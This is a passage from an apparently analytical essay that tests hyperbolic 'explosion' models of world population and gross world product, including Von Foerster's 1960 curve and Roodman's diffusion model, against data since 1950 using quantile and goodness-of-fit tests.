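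Even a holdout test is only partly blind, because modern researchers already know what happened after the cut-off date when they choose it and the equation. Korotayev and Malkov ended their data in 1973 because they believed that hyperbolic growth had stopped in the early 1970s. Von Foerster and colleagues made a rare true forecast, since they published their curve in 1960, before the slowdown began.

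A model with noise predicts a distribution of outcomes, so where the actual outcome falls in that distribution, called its predicted quantile, matters more than the size of the miss. Suppose GWP is 100 today and a fitted model produces ten equally likely values for ten years from now: 110, 124, 135, 144, 152, 161, 172, 187, 212 and 270. If GWP turns out to be 138, three of the ten values are lower, so the predicted quantile is 0.3, or the 30th percentile.

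For the next decade, the simulation starts from the actual value of 138 rather than the predicted median of about 156. The quantile therefore shows whether growth was slow given the economy's actual size at the start of that decade. A forecast that was never updated would accumulate errors and soon look much worse.

Roodman applied this test to the early Industrial Revolution. He fitted the model to the data through 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. The actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of these paths, so growth had been faster than in almost all the simulations. In tests of this kind, Roodman varies the fitted constants from path to path to allow for uncertainty about their true values. The fits often fail for the earliest dates, which have too few observations before them, and become stable only around 1500. This leaves fourteen quantiles, from 1600 to 2019.

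If the model is correct, each quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the one before. A single quantile of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable, but six in a row below 0.3 would have a probability of about 0.0007. Researchers can check separately whether the quantiles are evenly distributed and whether they are independent.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each value in that range, it compares the share of quantiles below the value with the value itself, and it takes the largest gap. If 60% of the quantiles lie below 0.3, for example, the gap there is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Rejecting the model at the usual 5% level requires a gap of about 0.23 with 35 observations and about 0.48 with seven. These standard thresholds are too high if the researcher estimated the model's constants from the same data,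 because fitting the model pulls the quantiles towards an even spread.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't take the order of the quantiles into account. The quantiles 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 are evenly spread, but they decline steadily, which independent draws would rarely do. A test for serial correlation detects such patterns by comparing each quantile with the one before it. Roodman's preferred fit passes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but fails the serial correlation test, and Roodman notes that it may have passed only because the sample is small.

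Serial correlation suggests that the equation leaves something out. Roodman's model bases its forecast only on the current level of GWP, so two worlds with a GWP of $74 trillion get the same forecast even if one has been growing at 2% a year and the other at 7%. If slow growth tends to persist, the model will keep predicting a recovery to the hyperbolic rate, and actual GWP will repeatedly fall in the low quantiles of its forecasts.

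### Annual or ten-yearly data

GWP figures exist for every year since 1950, and a researcher can use all of them or only one per decade. For a correct diffusion model, the choice should hardly matter, because the likelihood gives short intervals the right weight. But for Roodman's model, using annual data lowers B from 0.55 to 0.43 and moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2073.

Roodman's explanation is the business cycle. After a boom, GWP is above its trend and tends to grow slowly; after a recession, it is below trend and tends to grow quickly. In annual data, high levels therefore tend to come before slow growth. Because annual figures exist only for the modern period, when GWP is large, this pattern makes size appear to add less to growth, which lowers the estimate of B. Data at ten-year intervals smooth out much of the cycle, so Roodman mildly prefers them.

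The noise term probably also contributes to the change in B. Annual figures show clearly how steady modern growth has been, and lowering B is one way to make the equation's shocks smaller in a large economy. In the annual fit, the standard deviation of the noise in 2019 falls from about 10 points to less than 5. If the noise term does contribute, some of the change in B comes from the volatility of modern growth and has little to do with whether growth is accelerating.

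Annual data also make the goodness-of-fit tests more powerful, because they increase the sample from 35 observations to 97. Roodman's model then fails the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as well as the test for serial correlation. That failure is hard to interpret, because an ordinary business cycle would violate the model's assumptions even if the long-run curve were right. Data at ten-year intervals are better suited to testing whether growth is accelerating, but they provide very few points.

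### How much a few decades can show

The years from 1950 to 2019 contain only seven ten-year intervals, the last a year short. Using the 69 annual growth rates instead does not provide ten times as much evidence about the trend. If the noise behaves like a diffusion, the precision of an estimated growth trend depends on how many years the data span. More frequent observations mainly improve the estimate of the noise.

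The more noise a model assumes, the less a slow decade counts against it. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, average growth over ten years has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. A decade that falls three points short of the prediction would be at roughly the 17th percentile, which is low but not alarming. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points a year and no persistence from year to year, the same shortfall would be almost seven standard deviations. Roodman's tests assume noise close to the first figure, so slow growth in recent decades counts only weakly against the hyperbola in those tests.

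When growth persists from one decade to the next, each additional decade provides less new evidence. Suppose the correlation between one decade's growth and the next's is 0.5. A standard approximation multiplies the number of observations by (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), so seven decades provide about as much information on average growth as 2.3 independent ones. Davidson later built a correction for serial correlation into a forecast. Without such a correction, a researcher who treats each slow decade as a separate failure will overstate the evidence against the model.

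Separate regions could in principle provide more independent cases, but Roodman found too little data. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting the model to Eurasia alone changes little. McEvedy and Jones give population estimates for only seven dates in the Americas before European contact.

The fall in birth rates could by itself lower every later quantile, so the results for recent decades may also share a single cause. Whether that fall should count heavily against the models depends on why it happened and whether it will last, and testing the quantiles cannot determine either.

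## Did world population follow the curve after 1950?

Until about 1994, world population stayed above the curve that Von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, but its growth rate had already fallen below the curve's in the 1970s. For mid-2025 the curve gives 131 billion people, sixteen times the actual number. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with about 8.3 billion people alive.

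### The 1960 equation

The three authors worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the time of Christ and 1958, many of them from encyclopedias and almanacs, and tried to remove figures that merely copied one another. They left the 1958 figure out of the fit. Least squares, which picks the constants with the smallest total squared error, gave

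N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent of 0.99 on the time left corresponds to a scale exponent B of 1.01. The decimal .87 puts the explosion date in mid-November. The authors gave the date an error of ±5.5 years and reported that the curve typically missed the data by about 7%.

They thought their date was quite secure. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. They also ran the curve backwards and got about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from Deevey's estimate of 125,000. But the curve doesn't reach a single person until 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

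The forecast was conditional. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia. To prevent this, the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Fertility has since fallen close to that level. The forecast's failure still counts against the equation as a description of population growth, because the equation contains nothing that would make growth slow down.

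### The argument in *Science*

The 1960 paper started a dispute in *Science* that ran into 1962 and included the demographers Ansley Coale and Harold Dorn. Demographers explained population growth by fertility and mortality, while the paper put more weight on people's ability to communicate and so enlarge the resources available to them. The two sides also disagreed about how to use data. Demographers usually made projections by calculating what would follow from assumed birth and death rates, whereas the paper extrapolated the total population directly. Two replies to the critics appeared in 1961, and a third, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", appeared in 1962.

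Demographers had not forecast well themselves. In 1945 Frank Notestein, who directed Princeton's Office of Population Research, predicted a world population of 3.3 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, and the 1960 curve gives 7.0 billion. The curve's error was much smaller, though Notestein was forecasting 55 years ahead rather than 40.

A clear advantage of the demographers' approach is that it keeps track of births. On the 1960 curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it eventually exceeds anything human biology allows. The physicist Richard Fowler supported a very similar equation, but he warned in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) that the growth rate it implied was fast approaching the limits of female fertility and longer life. He thought the equation would probably be more useful for studying the past than the future.

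Fowler's figures for the United States suggest a rough upper limit on population growth. In 1790, Americans had about six births a year for every 100 people. If the whole world had children at that rate and nobody died, population would grow by about 6% a year. The growth rate implied by the 1960 curve passes 6% in 2010, so the curve was almost certain to fail by then, whatever happened to birth rates.

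### How the forecast did

The predictions in the table are for the middle of each year. The actual populations are from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and the actual growth rates are approximate averages for the surrounding years.

| Year | Predicted population (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Actual relative to predicted | Predicted growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
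|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | +12% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | +4% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | −12% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | −38% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | −72% | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | −94% | 72 | 0.9 |

The stated error in the date is too small to explain why the forecast failed. If the explosion date moves 5.5 years later and the other constants stay the same, the curve still gives about 27 billion people for 2025.

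The last few rows exaggerate the failure because the curve is so steep near the explosion date that any shortfall becomes enormous. A fairer test is to use the equation to calculate a growth rate from the actual population. For the 8.2 billion people of 2025, that rate is 4.4% a year, far below the curve's 72% but still about five times the actual rate. For the 4.1 billion people of 1975, it is 2.2%, slightly above the actual 1.9%. On this test too, actual growth fell below the equation's rate in the early 1970s, and the gap has widened ever since.

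### Why early checks looked good

World population grew faster than the curve predicted until around 1975, when it peaked at 12% above the curve. It then grew more slowly than predicted, and took almost twenty years to fall back to the curve.

In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin checked the forecast in a letter to *Science* titled "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" and found that it was on target. World population was above the curve, and the actual and predicted growth rates were both 1.9%. But the actual rate had been falling since 1968, when it was 2.1%, while the predicted rate had risen from 1.7%. A few years of decline could easily have been temporary, so Serrin had little reason to think the trend had changed.

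Population levels seemed to support the equation for a long time afterwards. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who had followed the debate, published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was then about 7% above the curve, although it was growing about a third more slowly than the equation implied. The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the original paper's publication and its explosion date. Whether this is correct depends on the month, because population fell below the curve at about that time.

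In 1973, world population was about 12% above the curve, well outside the fit's typical error of 7%. The excess was a sign that the curve didn't fit the postwar years especially well, even before growth slowed, but people who feared a population explosion naturally read it as confirmation. Popular accounts have tended to repeat the early verdict. Futility Closet's blog post *No Vacancy* (2007), for example, describes the equation as having stayed on track through 1973.

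### A curve fitted only to data before 1900

The 1960 curve had the benefit of data from the first half of the twentieth century. The political scientist Rein Taagepera asked what happens without them. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, averaged up to nine published estimates for each date and fitted a hyperbola to the years 400 to 1900:

P = 34.3 × 10⁹ / (1980 − t)^0.70

This curve stays within about 5% of the estimates for most of those 1,500 years. The exceptions are a surge in the thirteenth century, the Black Death and another surge around 1850. Its B is 1.43, and it reaches infinity in 1980.

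The curve quickly becomes too high after 1900, overestimating population by 12% in 1940, 26% in 1950 and 87% in 1970. Taagepera concludes that population began to fall below its earlier path soon after 1900, and that estimates made between 1958 and 1979 gave explosion dates from 2005 to 2027 only because their data already included some of the slowdown.

This holdout test gives a very different answer from the 1960 forecast. If the curve is fitted to data up to the 1950s, population keeps up with it until the 1990s. If the fit stops in 1900, population is already far below the curve by 1950. Two world wars account for some of that shortfall. The older data are also less accurate, and a curve that explodes only 80 years after its last observation will magnify small errors. I would put less weight on the date of 1900 than on the general lesson that how long population "followed the curve" depends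 heavily on which years are used to fit it.

### Kremer's regressions and Roodman's diffusion model

Kremer's regression of growth rates on population size gives a B of 1.22 (standard error 0.11) with data up to 1960, but only 1.03 with the full series, which runs to 1990.

A few late observations have this much influence because they come from when population was largest. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, starting from 3.0 billion, and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, starting from 4.4 billion. If B were 1.22, that increase in population should have raised growth to about 3.2%. A single power law can't rise for thousands of years and then turn down, so the fitted B falls, which makes growth less sensitive to population throughout history. The lower B is still far above zero, so the regression still supports a hyperbola even though its newest observations don't follow one.

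Roodman's diffusion model, fitted to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, lowers B much further, to about half Kremer's 1.03. The extra decades of slow growth probably explain part of the difference, but the two studies also use different methods and starting dates. The model's median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

The formula for years left, 1/(B × current growth rate), shows why the date is so late. With Kremer's B of 1.03 and growth of 2.1%, the rate in 1968, the explosion is 46 years away. Halving B doubles the wait, and halving the growth rate doubles it again, to about 185 years. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in fertility, which the model cannot predict. The model can fit such a fall with a lower B or more randomness, and its noise estimate is indeed larger for population than for GWP.

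The projected date of the explosion will keep moving later if growth keeps slowing. With B at 0.52, growth of 1.1% in 2019 puts the explosion in the 2190s, while growth of 0.9% in 2025 puts it around 2240, about 45 years later. The standard error of 48 years describes uncertainty within the model, so it doesn't cover the possibility that population will peak and never explode. Roodman also considers the model better suited to GWP than to population, because population growth depends on other inputs besides the number of people.

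### Newer equations that still accelerate

Later authors have often changed when the hyperbola begins. Fowler needed two growth constants, one for the years before 1600 and another, about 2.4 times as large, for the years since. His curve then differed from the estimates for 1600 to 1978 by an average of only 4.3%. Yakovenko starts the hyperbola around 1700 and finds that the speed of population growth quadrupled at that point. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* similarly defends the 1960 equation for the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, because its analysis of relative growth rates favours that period. A starting date works like an extra parameter, because the author can choose the one that gives the best fit. Changing it improves the description of the past but does not help the curve match the slowdown.

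Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the hyperbola from interactions between pairs of people. A population of N people contains roughly N²/2 pairs, so if the number of people added each year is proportional to the number of pairs, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N. Bellina and colleagues fit this curve to population from 1000 to 2020 and argue, much as Ord does, that the infinity disappears when growth happens in steps rather than continuously.

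That argument addresses the infinity but not the evidence since the 1970s. In the stepwise version, a population of 8 billion should still have about twice the growth rate of a population of 4 billion. Between 1975 and 2025 population doubled, but its growth rate roughly halved.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) obtains the hyperbola from a broader equation,

dy/dt = (y/τ)·e^(Ky)

τ is a time constant, and K measures how population size affects each person's contribution to growth. When Ky is small, e^(Ky) is close to 1 + Ky, so growth is approximately y/τ + Ky²/τ. The first term gives exponential growth and the second gives hyperbolic growth. If K is positive, population in this simplified equation reaches infinity at a finite date, and close to that date the equation has the same form as the 1960 curve. But Ky is no longer small near that date, so the simplification is least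 accurate there. The paper describes the match as local.

The extra exponential term adds little to the fit. Fowler tested for such a term and calculated that a steady exponential component of more than about 0.00015% a year since 1600 would have shown up in the data. A negative K would make growth slow as population rises, as has happened recently. But K would have to change sign to produce both the long acceleration and the slowdown, and nothing in the equation accounts for that change.

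### Curves that level off

Taagepera added a ceiling to the pre-1900 hyperbola:

P = A / [ln(b + e^((D−t)/τ))]^M

Long before the date D, the exponential term is so much larger than b that the logarithm is almost exactly (D − t)/τ, and the formula reduces to the hyperbola. Long after D, the exponential term approaches zero and population levels off at A/(ln b)^M. The fit keeps the plain hyperbola's date of 1980 for D and its exponent of 0.70 for M. It sets A to 3.83 billion, b to 1.28 and τ to 22.9 years, so the ceiling is 10.2 billion.

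The new curve adds two constants to the plain hyperbola. The constant b sets the population ceiling, and τ sets how quickly growth responds as population approaches it. Taagepera interprets τ as roughly the time a newborn takes to become an adult and need a full share of resources. The new curve fits much better. For 1970, it gives 3.73 billion people and the plain hyperbola gives 6.8 billion, compared with an estimate of 3.67 billion. But its growth rate peaks at 1.6% in 1977–78, whereas actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968. It also fails for the distant past, giving 47 million people for 10,000 BCE, thirteen times the average estimate.

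The fit used data up to 2010, so the years since then provide a short test. For mid-2025, the formula gives a population of 8.0 billion, growing at 0.85% a year. The UN's figures are 8.2 billion and about the same growth rate. The formula does well, but a straight line comes closer to the total population. Extending the 2000–2010 increase of about 85 million people a year gives 8.3 billion for 2025, within 1% of the UN's figure. Fifteen years of data are too few to show that the ceiling is real.

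Different assumptions can also produce a very different ceiling. An earlier model reviewed by Taagepera, in which population and the Earth's carrying capacity raise each other, levels off at 17 billion. It also has population growth accelerating and later slowing, but it fits most of the last two millennia less closely, to within 25%. Adding a ceiling makes a curve fit the recent data much better, but the better fit doesn't establish how many people there will eventually be.

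Yakovenko replaces the explosion with a peak, using one additional constant:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Centuries before 2030, the 32 years hardly matter and the curve is nearly a simple hyperbola. Closer to 2030, they keep the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks and then declines. The formula gives growth of about 1.4% in 2010, close to the actual rate, but only 0.4% in mid-2025, less than half the actual rate. It is symmetrical around 2030, so population in 2060 would be back to its level in 2000. The UN expects growth to continue until the 2080s, and even the much lower projection by Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak in 2056.

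## Did world output follow the curve after 1950?

From 1950 to about 1980, world output grew faster than Roodman's fitted equation predicts. Since then it has grown more slowly than predicted, by a widening margin. For 2019 to 2026, the equation's central forecast is about 7.5% growth a year, while the actual average was about 3%. That error is large, though smaller than the one for population.

Most of the evidence comes from Roodman's study of gross world product, which he completed in June 2020 and posted to a preprint archive in May 2026. Its data still end in 2019, so the years since then can be used to test the model on data it was not fitted to.

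### Four versions of the fit

Roodman fitted his diffusion equation to GWP four times, starting in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE and using annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950. The table gives standard errors in brackets. Its last two columns give p-values for two tests, one of whether the quantiles are evenly spread and one of whether they are independent. A p-value below 0.05 counts against the model.

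| Data start | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date | Growth in 2019 implied by that date | Evenness test (p) | Independence test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 4.7% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 7.2% | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 4.3% | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
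| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | 6.5% | 0.49 | 0.007 |

The implied growth rates come from the formula for years left. For example, an explosion in 2047 was 28 years away in 2019, which implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. GWP in Roodman's series grew by 2.9% in 2019, so every version implies growth between 1.5 and 2.5 times the actual rate.

Roodman's preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE and uses data at ten-year intervals, which smooth out the business cycle. Starting then rather than earlier excludes the period before language, which he says emerged 40,000–50,000 years ago. Before language, a technology such as the handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it, so the link between population and innovation was probably different.

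With the longer series and annual data after 1950, the equation gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at the level of 1 million BCE never takes off. Only one of 99 simulated histories exploded. Roodman offers two explanations for this odd result. Humanity may have been very lucky, since only the lucky histories contain anyone to write about them. Or the model may leave out something important, which he thinks it surely does. The 98% figure reflects the choice of data more than it reflects history, because the chance is 61% with ten-yearly data, 15% with annual data from 10,000 BCE, and about one in six billion in the preferred version.

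Starting from output in 2019, the preferred version puts the chance that GWP never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, which the recent data call into question.

### A good fit to a very wide forecast

In the study's most favourable result, GWP stays mainly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen.

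The result is less precise than it sounds because the simulated histories differ enormously. In a plot of twenty of them, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. With the constants at their best-fit values, half of all histories explode by 1527. After that date the median simulated output is infinite, so the range from the 40th to the 60th percentile has no finite upper limit. An actual economy near the middle of such a range took off at an unremarkable time, which is very weak evidence of whether growth in a particular decade matched the equation.

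### Growth decade by decade

Predicted quantiles are more informative because each forecast starts from actual output at the previous date. The forecasts and approximate percentiles in the table are based on the constants of the preferred fit. The last column uses the same constants to show the median explosion date implied by output at the end of each period.

| Period | Central forecast (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) | Percentile of actual output | Explosion date implied at end of period |
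|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 96 | 2052 |
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 92 | 2040 |
| 1970–80 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 67 | 2037 |
| 1980–90 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 43 | 2038 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 34 | 2041 |
| 2000–10 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 34 | 2043 |
| 2010–19 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 22 | 2047 |
| 2019–26 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 16 | 2051 |

The forecast growth rate more than quadruples over the period, while the actual rate falls by about a third. In the 1950s and 1960s the economy grew more than twice as fast as forecast, which moved the implied explosion date earlier. Since about 1980 the date has moved later, whereas on a true hyperbola it would stay fixed.

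Roodman reports the same pattern in his own quantiles. They rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, but the seven from 1960 to 2019 are in strictly descending order. If those seven were independent, as the model requires, the chance of that order would be 1 in 5,040. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, since people notice such patterns only after seeing the data. The preferred fit also fails the formal test for serial correlation, which doesn't have this problem.

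In the table, the high quantiles from the postwar boom offset the low ones since 1980, so the whole set looks fairly evenly spread and the preferred fit can pass the evenness test.

Those quantiles come from a fit already adjusted to the recent slowdown. The pattern is sharper in Roodman's holdout tests, where output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, even though the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth up to 1820. The study describes the observations since 1960 as low, while Roodman's article for general readers singles out the four from 1990 onward. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history.

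### Output has fallen behind before

Roodman doubts that anyone can tell whether the present slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

His data contain a much longer shortfall than the present one. GWP rose from $78 billion in the year 1 to $120 billion in 1000, an average of 0.04% a year. For an economy the size of the one in year 1, the preferred equation predicts growth of about 0.16% a year, four times as much. Starting from that year, it gives a median explosion date in the thirteenth century. Output fell far behind this path and then, between 1820 and 1913, grew faster than the equation predicts.

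This precedent shows that a long shortfall can end, so slow growth since 1980 doesn't rule out another acceleration. But a forecaster in the year 1 who trusted the equation would have dated the explosion at least 800 years too early. If the precedent applies today, a date such as 2047 could also be wrong by centuries.

### How much should growth have risen?

A simple check needs only the scale exponent. If B is 0.55, an eightfold rise in output multiplies growth by 8^0.55, or about 3.1.

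Gross world product passed eight times its 1960 level around 2016. According to the curve, that increase should have raised annual growth from its 1960s average of 5.0% to about 16%. Instead, growth averaged 3.6% a year in the 2010s.

The 1960s were a boom, so starting the comparison there makes the model look worse. It does better when the comparison starts before the First World War, because growth did rise over that longer period, from an average of 2.1% a year in 1870 to 1913 to 3.7% in 2000 to 2019. But output was about 30 times as large in the later period, so with B at 0.55 growth should have been more than six times as fast, and it was less than twice as fast.

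A lower B would reduce the gap. Roodman links B to research productivity through φ_A, a counterpart of Jones's φ in which the input to research is output rather than people. As with φ, a negative value means that ideas are getting harder to find. Under simplifying assumptions, including that every input grows when output does,

φ_A = 2B − 1/(2B)

The preferred fit gives a φ_A of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.18, so the return on research spending looks roughly constant over twelve thousand years. When Roodman adapts Bloom and colleagues' calculation for the United States from 1930 to 2015, he gets a φ_A of about −3. Putting that value into the formula gives a B of 0.15.

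Even that value of B is too high for the period since 1960. It implies that growth should have risen by about 40% as output grew almost ninefold, but growth fell. So in this model, research getting harder doesn't explain the slowdown by itself, and some other part of the feedback must have weakened.

### Could errors in the data explain the miss?

Ancient GWP could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so Roodman tested how much such errors matter. He multiplied every observation by e^(−h), where h is the HYDE database's error range for that date. This cut output in 10,000 BCE from $1.6 billion to about $0.6 billion and changed modern figures by only 1%. Multiplying by e^h instead raised the earliest figure to about $4.3 billion.

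With lower ancient output, B falls from 0.55 to 0.49 and the median explosion date moves from 2047 to 2050. With higher ancient output, B rises to 0.62 and the date moves to 2043. B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If the ancient economy was smaller, the same acceleration took place over a larger increase in size, so the response was weaker and B is lower.

Errors of this kind don't explain why the curve overestimates recent growth. The curve implies growth of 6.6% in 2019 with the lower B and an explosion in 2050, and 6.8% with the higher B and an explosion in 2043. Both are more than twice the actual rate.

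The test raises or lowers all the ancient figures together, which leaves growth between neighbouring dates almost unchanged. It would therefore not reveal the effect of a single bad estimate, such as a population figure for 5000 BCE that is four times too low. Such an error could change what the equation predicts for modern growth, but not whether modern growth sped up or slowed down.

Roodman also replaced his own series with De Long's. De Long's data end in 2000, so Roodman ended his own series there too to make the comparison fair.

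| Series, ending in 2000 | B | Median explosion date | Growth in 2000 implied by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 0.60 | 2031 | 5.4% |
| De Long | 0.52 | 2022 | 8.8% |

De Long's series gives a lower B but an earlier explosion, because the fitted growth rate in 2000 is so much higher. The median explosion date of 2022 has passed, but that alone doesn't refute the fit, since half the probability was on later years. The fitted growth rate is a better test. GWP grew by an average of 3.9% a year in the decade after 2000, less than half the fitted 8.8%.

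With data up to 2000, Roodman's own series gives a median explosion date of 2031, 31 years away. Adding data up to 2019 lowers B from 0.60 to 0.55 and moves the median date to 2047, 28 years away, so the expected wait shrank by only three years over those nineteen.

This comparison also tests the projected level of output against held-out data. A simple hyperbola that starts from actual GWP in 2000, with B at 0.595 and an explosion in 2031, reaches about $181 trillion in 2019. Actual GWP that year was $73.6 trillion, about 40% of the projected level.

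### Output per person

GWP grows partly because population grows, so Roodman also fitted the model to income per person. He used the world average and the figures for France, which served as a measure of the technological frontier. Both fits start in 10,000 BCE and use data at ten-year intervals after 1950.

For world income per person, B is 1.70 (standard error 0.34) and the median explosion date is 2028, give or take five years. A simple hyperbola with these constants gives annual growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and about 29% in 2026. Income per person actually grew by 1.8% in 2019. The fit fails the evenness test (p = 0.02) and is borderline on the independence test (p = 0.05).

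The French fit gives a B of 0.95 (standard error 0.26) and a median date of 2065 (standard error 43 years). It passes the evenness test (p = 0.43) and narrowly fails the independence test (p = 0.047), but both results are weak evidence because there are only 21 observations.

Both fits do even worse on the distant past. Simulations that start from income levels in 10,000 BCE typically explode before 6600 BCE. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly within a few centuries. Matching that sudden rise requires a high B, which also makes an early takeoff likely. Roodman also doesn't think the model suits income per person well. A society can reinvest its output in more capital, research or people, but income per person depends on all of these together and doesn't directly drive its own growth.

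The French record since 1960 also conflicts with the fit. Income per person rose 3.2-fold between 1960 and 2019, so with B at 0.95 its growth rate should have tripled. Instead, growth fell from 4.4% a year in the 1960s to 0.8% a year between 2010 and 2019. France's postwar catch-up with the United States explains part of the decline, but American growth, which was not affected by catch-up, did not accelerate either.

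### Output since 2019

The table compares world growth rates for 2020 to 2026 with the central path of Roodman's preferred fit, starting from actual output in 2019. The rates for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The 2025 rate is an estimate of 3.4%, reported in Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). The 2026 rate is the IMF's October forecast, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

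| Year | Predicted growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Predicted GWP (2019 = 100) | Actual GWP (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.7 | −2.7 | 107 | 97 |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 114 | 104 |
| 2022 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 122 | 108 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 131 | 111 |
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 142 | 115 |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 153 | 119 |
| 2026 | 8.6 | 3.1 (forecast) | 166 | 123 |

World output grew by less than a quarter in seven years, while the curve predicted growth of about two-thirds. Growth came close to the prediction only in 2021, when economies were recovering from the pandemic.

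The pandemic explains little of the shortfall. If GWP had kept growing at its 2010–19 average of 3.6%, it would have reached 128 in 2026, far below 166. The method of converting currencies also makes little difference. The rates in the table adjust for price differences between countries, as Roodman's series does. At market exchange rates, the figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) imply total growth of about 19% from 2019 to 2026, instead of 23%.

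Even so, actual output in 2026 is at about the 16th percentile of the model's forecast, which would not normally be low enough to reject a model. The forecast is this wide because the preferred fit assumes roughly 10 percentage points of noise in annual growth. Actual growth from 2020 to 2026 had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, even though that period includes a pandemic and the rebound from it. If annual growth varied by only 2.8 points and each year were independent, the shortfall would be more than four standard deviations. I would therefore give more weight to the size and direction of the miss than to its percentile.

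The implied explosion date has continued to move later. With Roodman's constants, the median date is 2051 when calculated from output in 2026, four years later than when calculated from output in 2019. The 2051 date still assumes that growth will immediately jump to the rate the equation gives for an economy of today's size. If growth instead starts at its actual rate of 3.1% and B stays at 0.55, the formula for years left gives about 59 years, or an explosion around 2085.

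## Does falling fertility explain why the models miss?

Falling fertility probably explains much of why the models miss, but not all of it. Long-run explosive models assume that higher output leads to more people. That stopped being true in rich countries around 1880, and world population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. Davidson considers this demographic transition the main reason economic growth stopped accelerating. Whether it is enough on its own depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Falling fertility also cannot explain why output growth slowed as early as the 1970s.

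### How output and population came apart

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) describes how population growth absorbed a shrinking share of output growth in western Europe. Between 1500 and 1820 it absorbed about two-thirds, so income per person rose by only 0.1–0.2% a year. That share fell to 40% from 1820 to 1870 and 20% from 1929 to 1990. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Annual births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century, although incomes had risen.

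There is good evidence that the link existed before then. Between 1551 and 1801, English people married more often when real wages were high. Studies of many other pre-industrial countries found that higher income raised births and reduced deaths. This evidence doesn't depend on how well any growth curve fits.

World population growth kept rising for almost a century after English fertility peaked, largely because death rates fell in poorer countries. Galor and Weil point out that imported medicine allowed these populations to grow far faster than Europe's ever had. Much of the postwar population boom therefore did not come from higher local output, which drives population growth in the explosive models. The boom may have hidden the weakening link between output and population growth in the world total, and it helps explain why population stayed above the 1960 curve for so long.

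### Kremer's extended model

In the simple model from the first section, population adjusts at once and income per person never changes. Kremer's extended model lets population adjust gradually. Population shrinks when people are very poor, grows faster as income rises to some level y*, and grows more slowly as income rises further, for reasons that include the rising value of parents' time and the cost of education.

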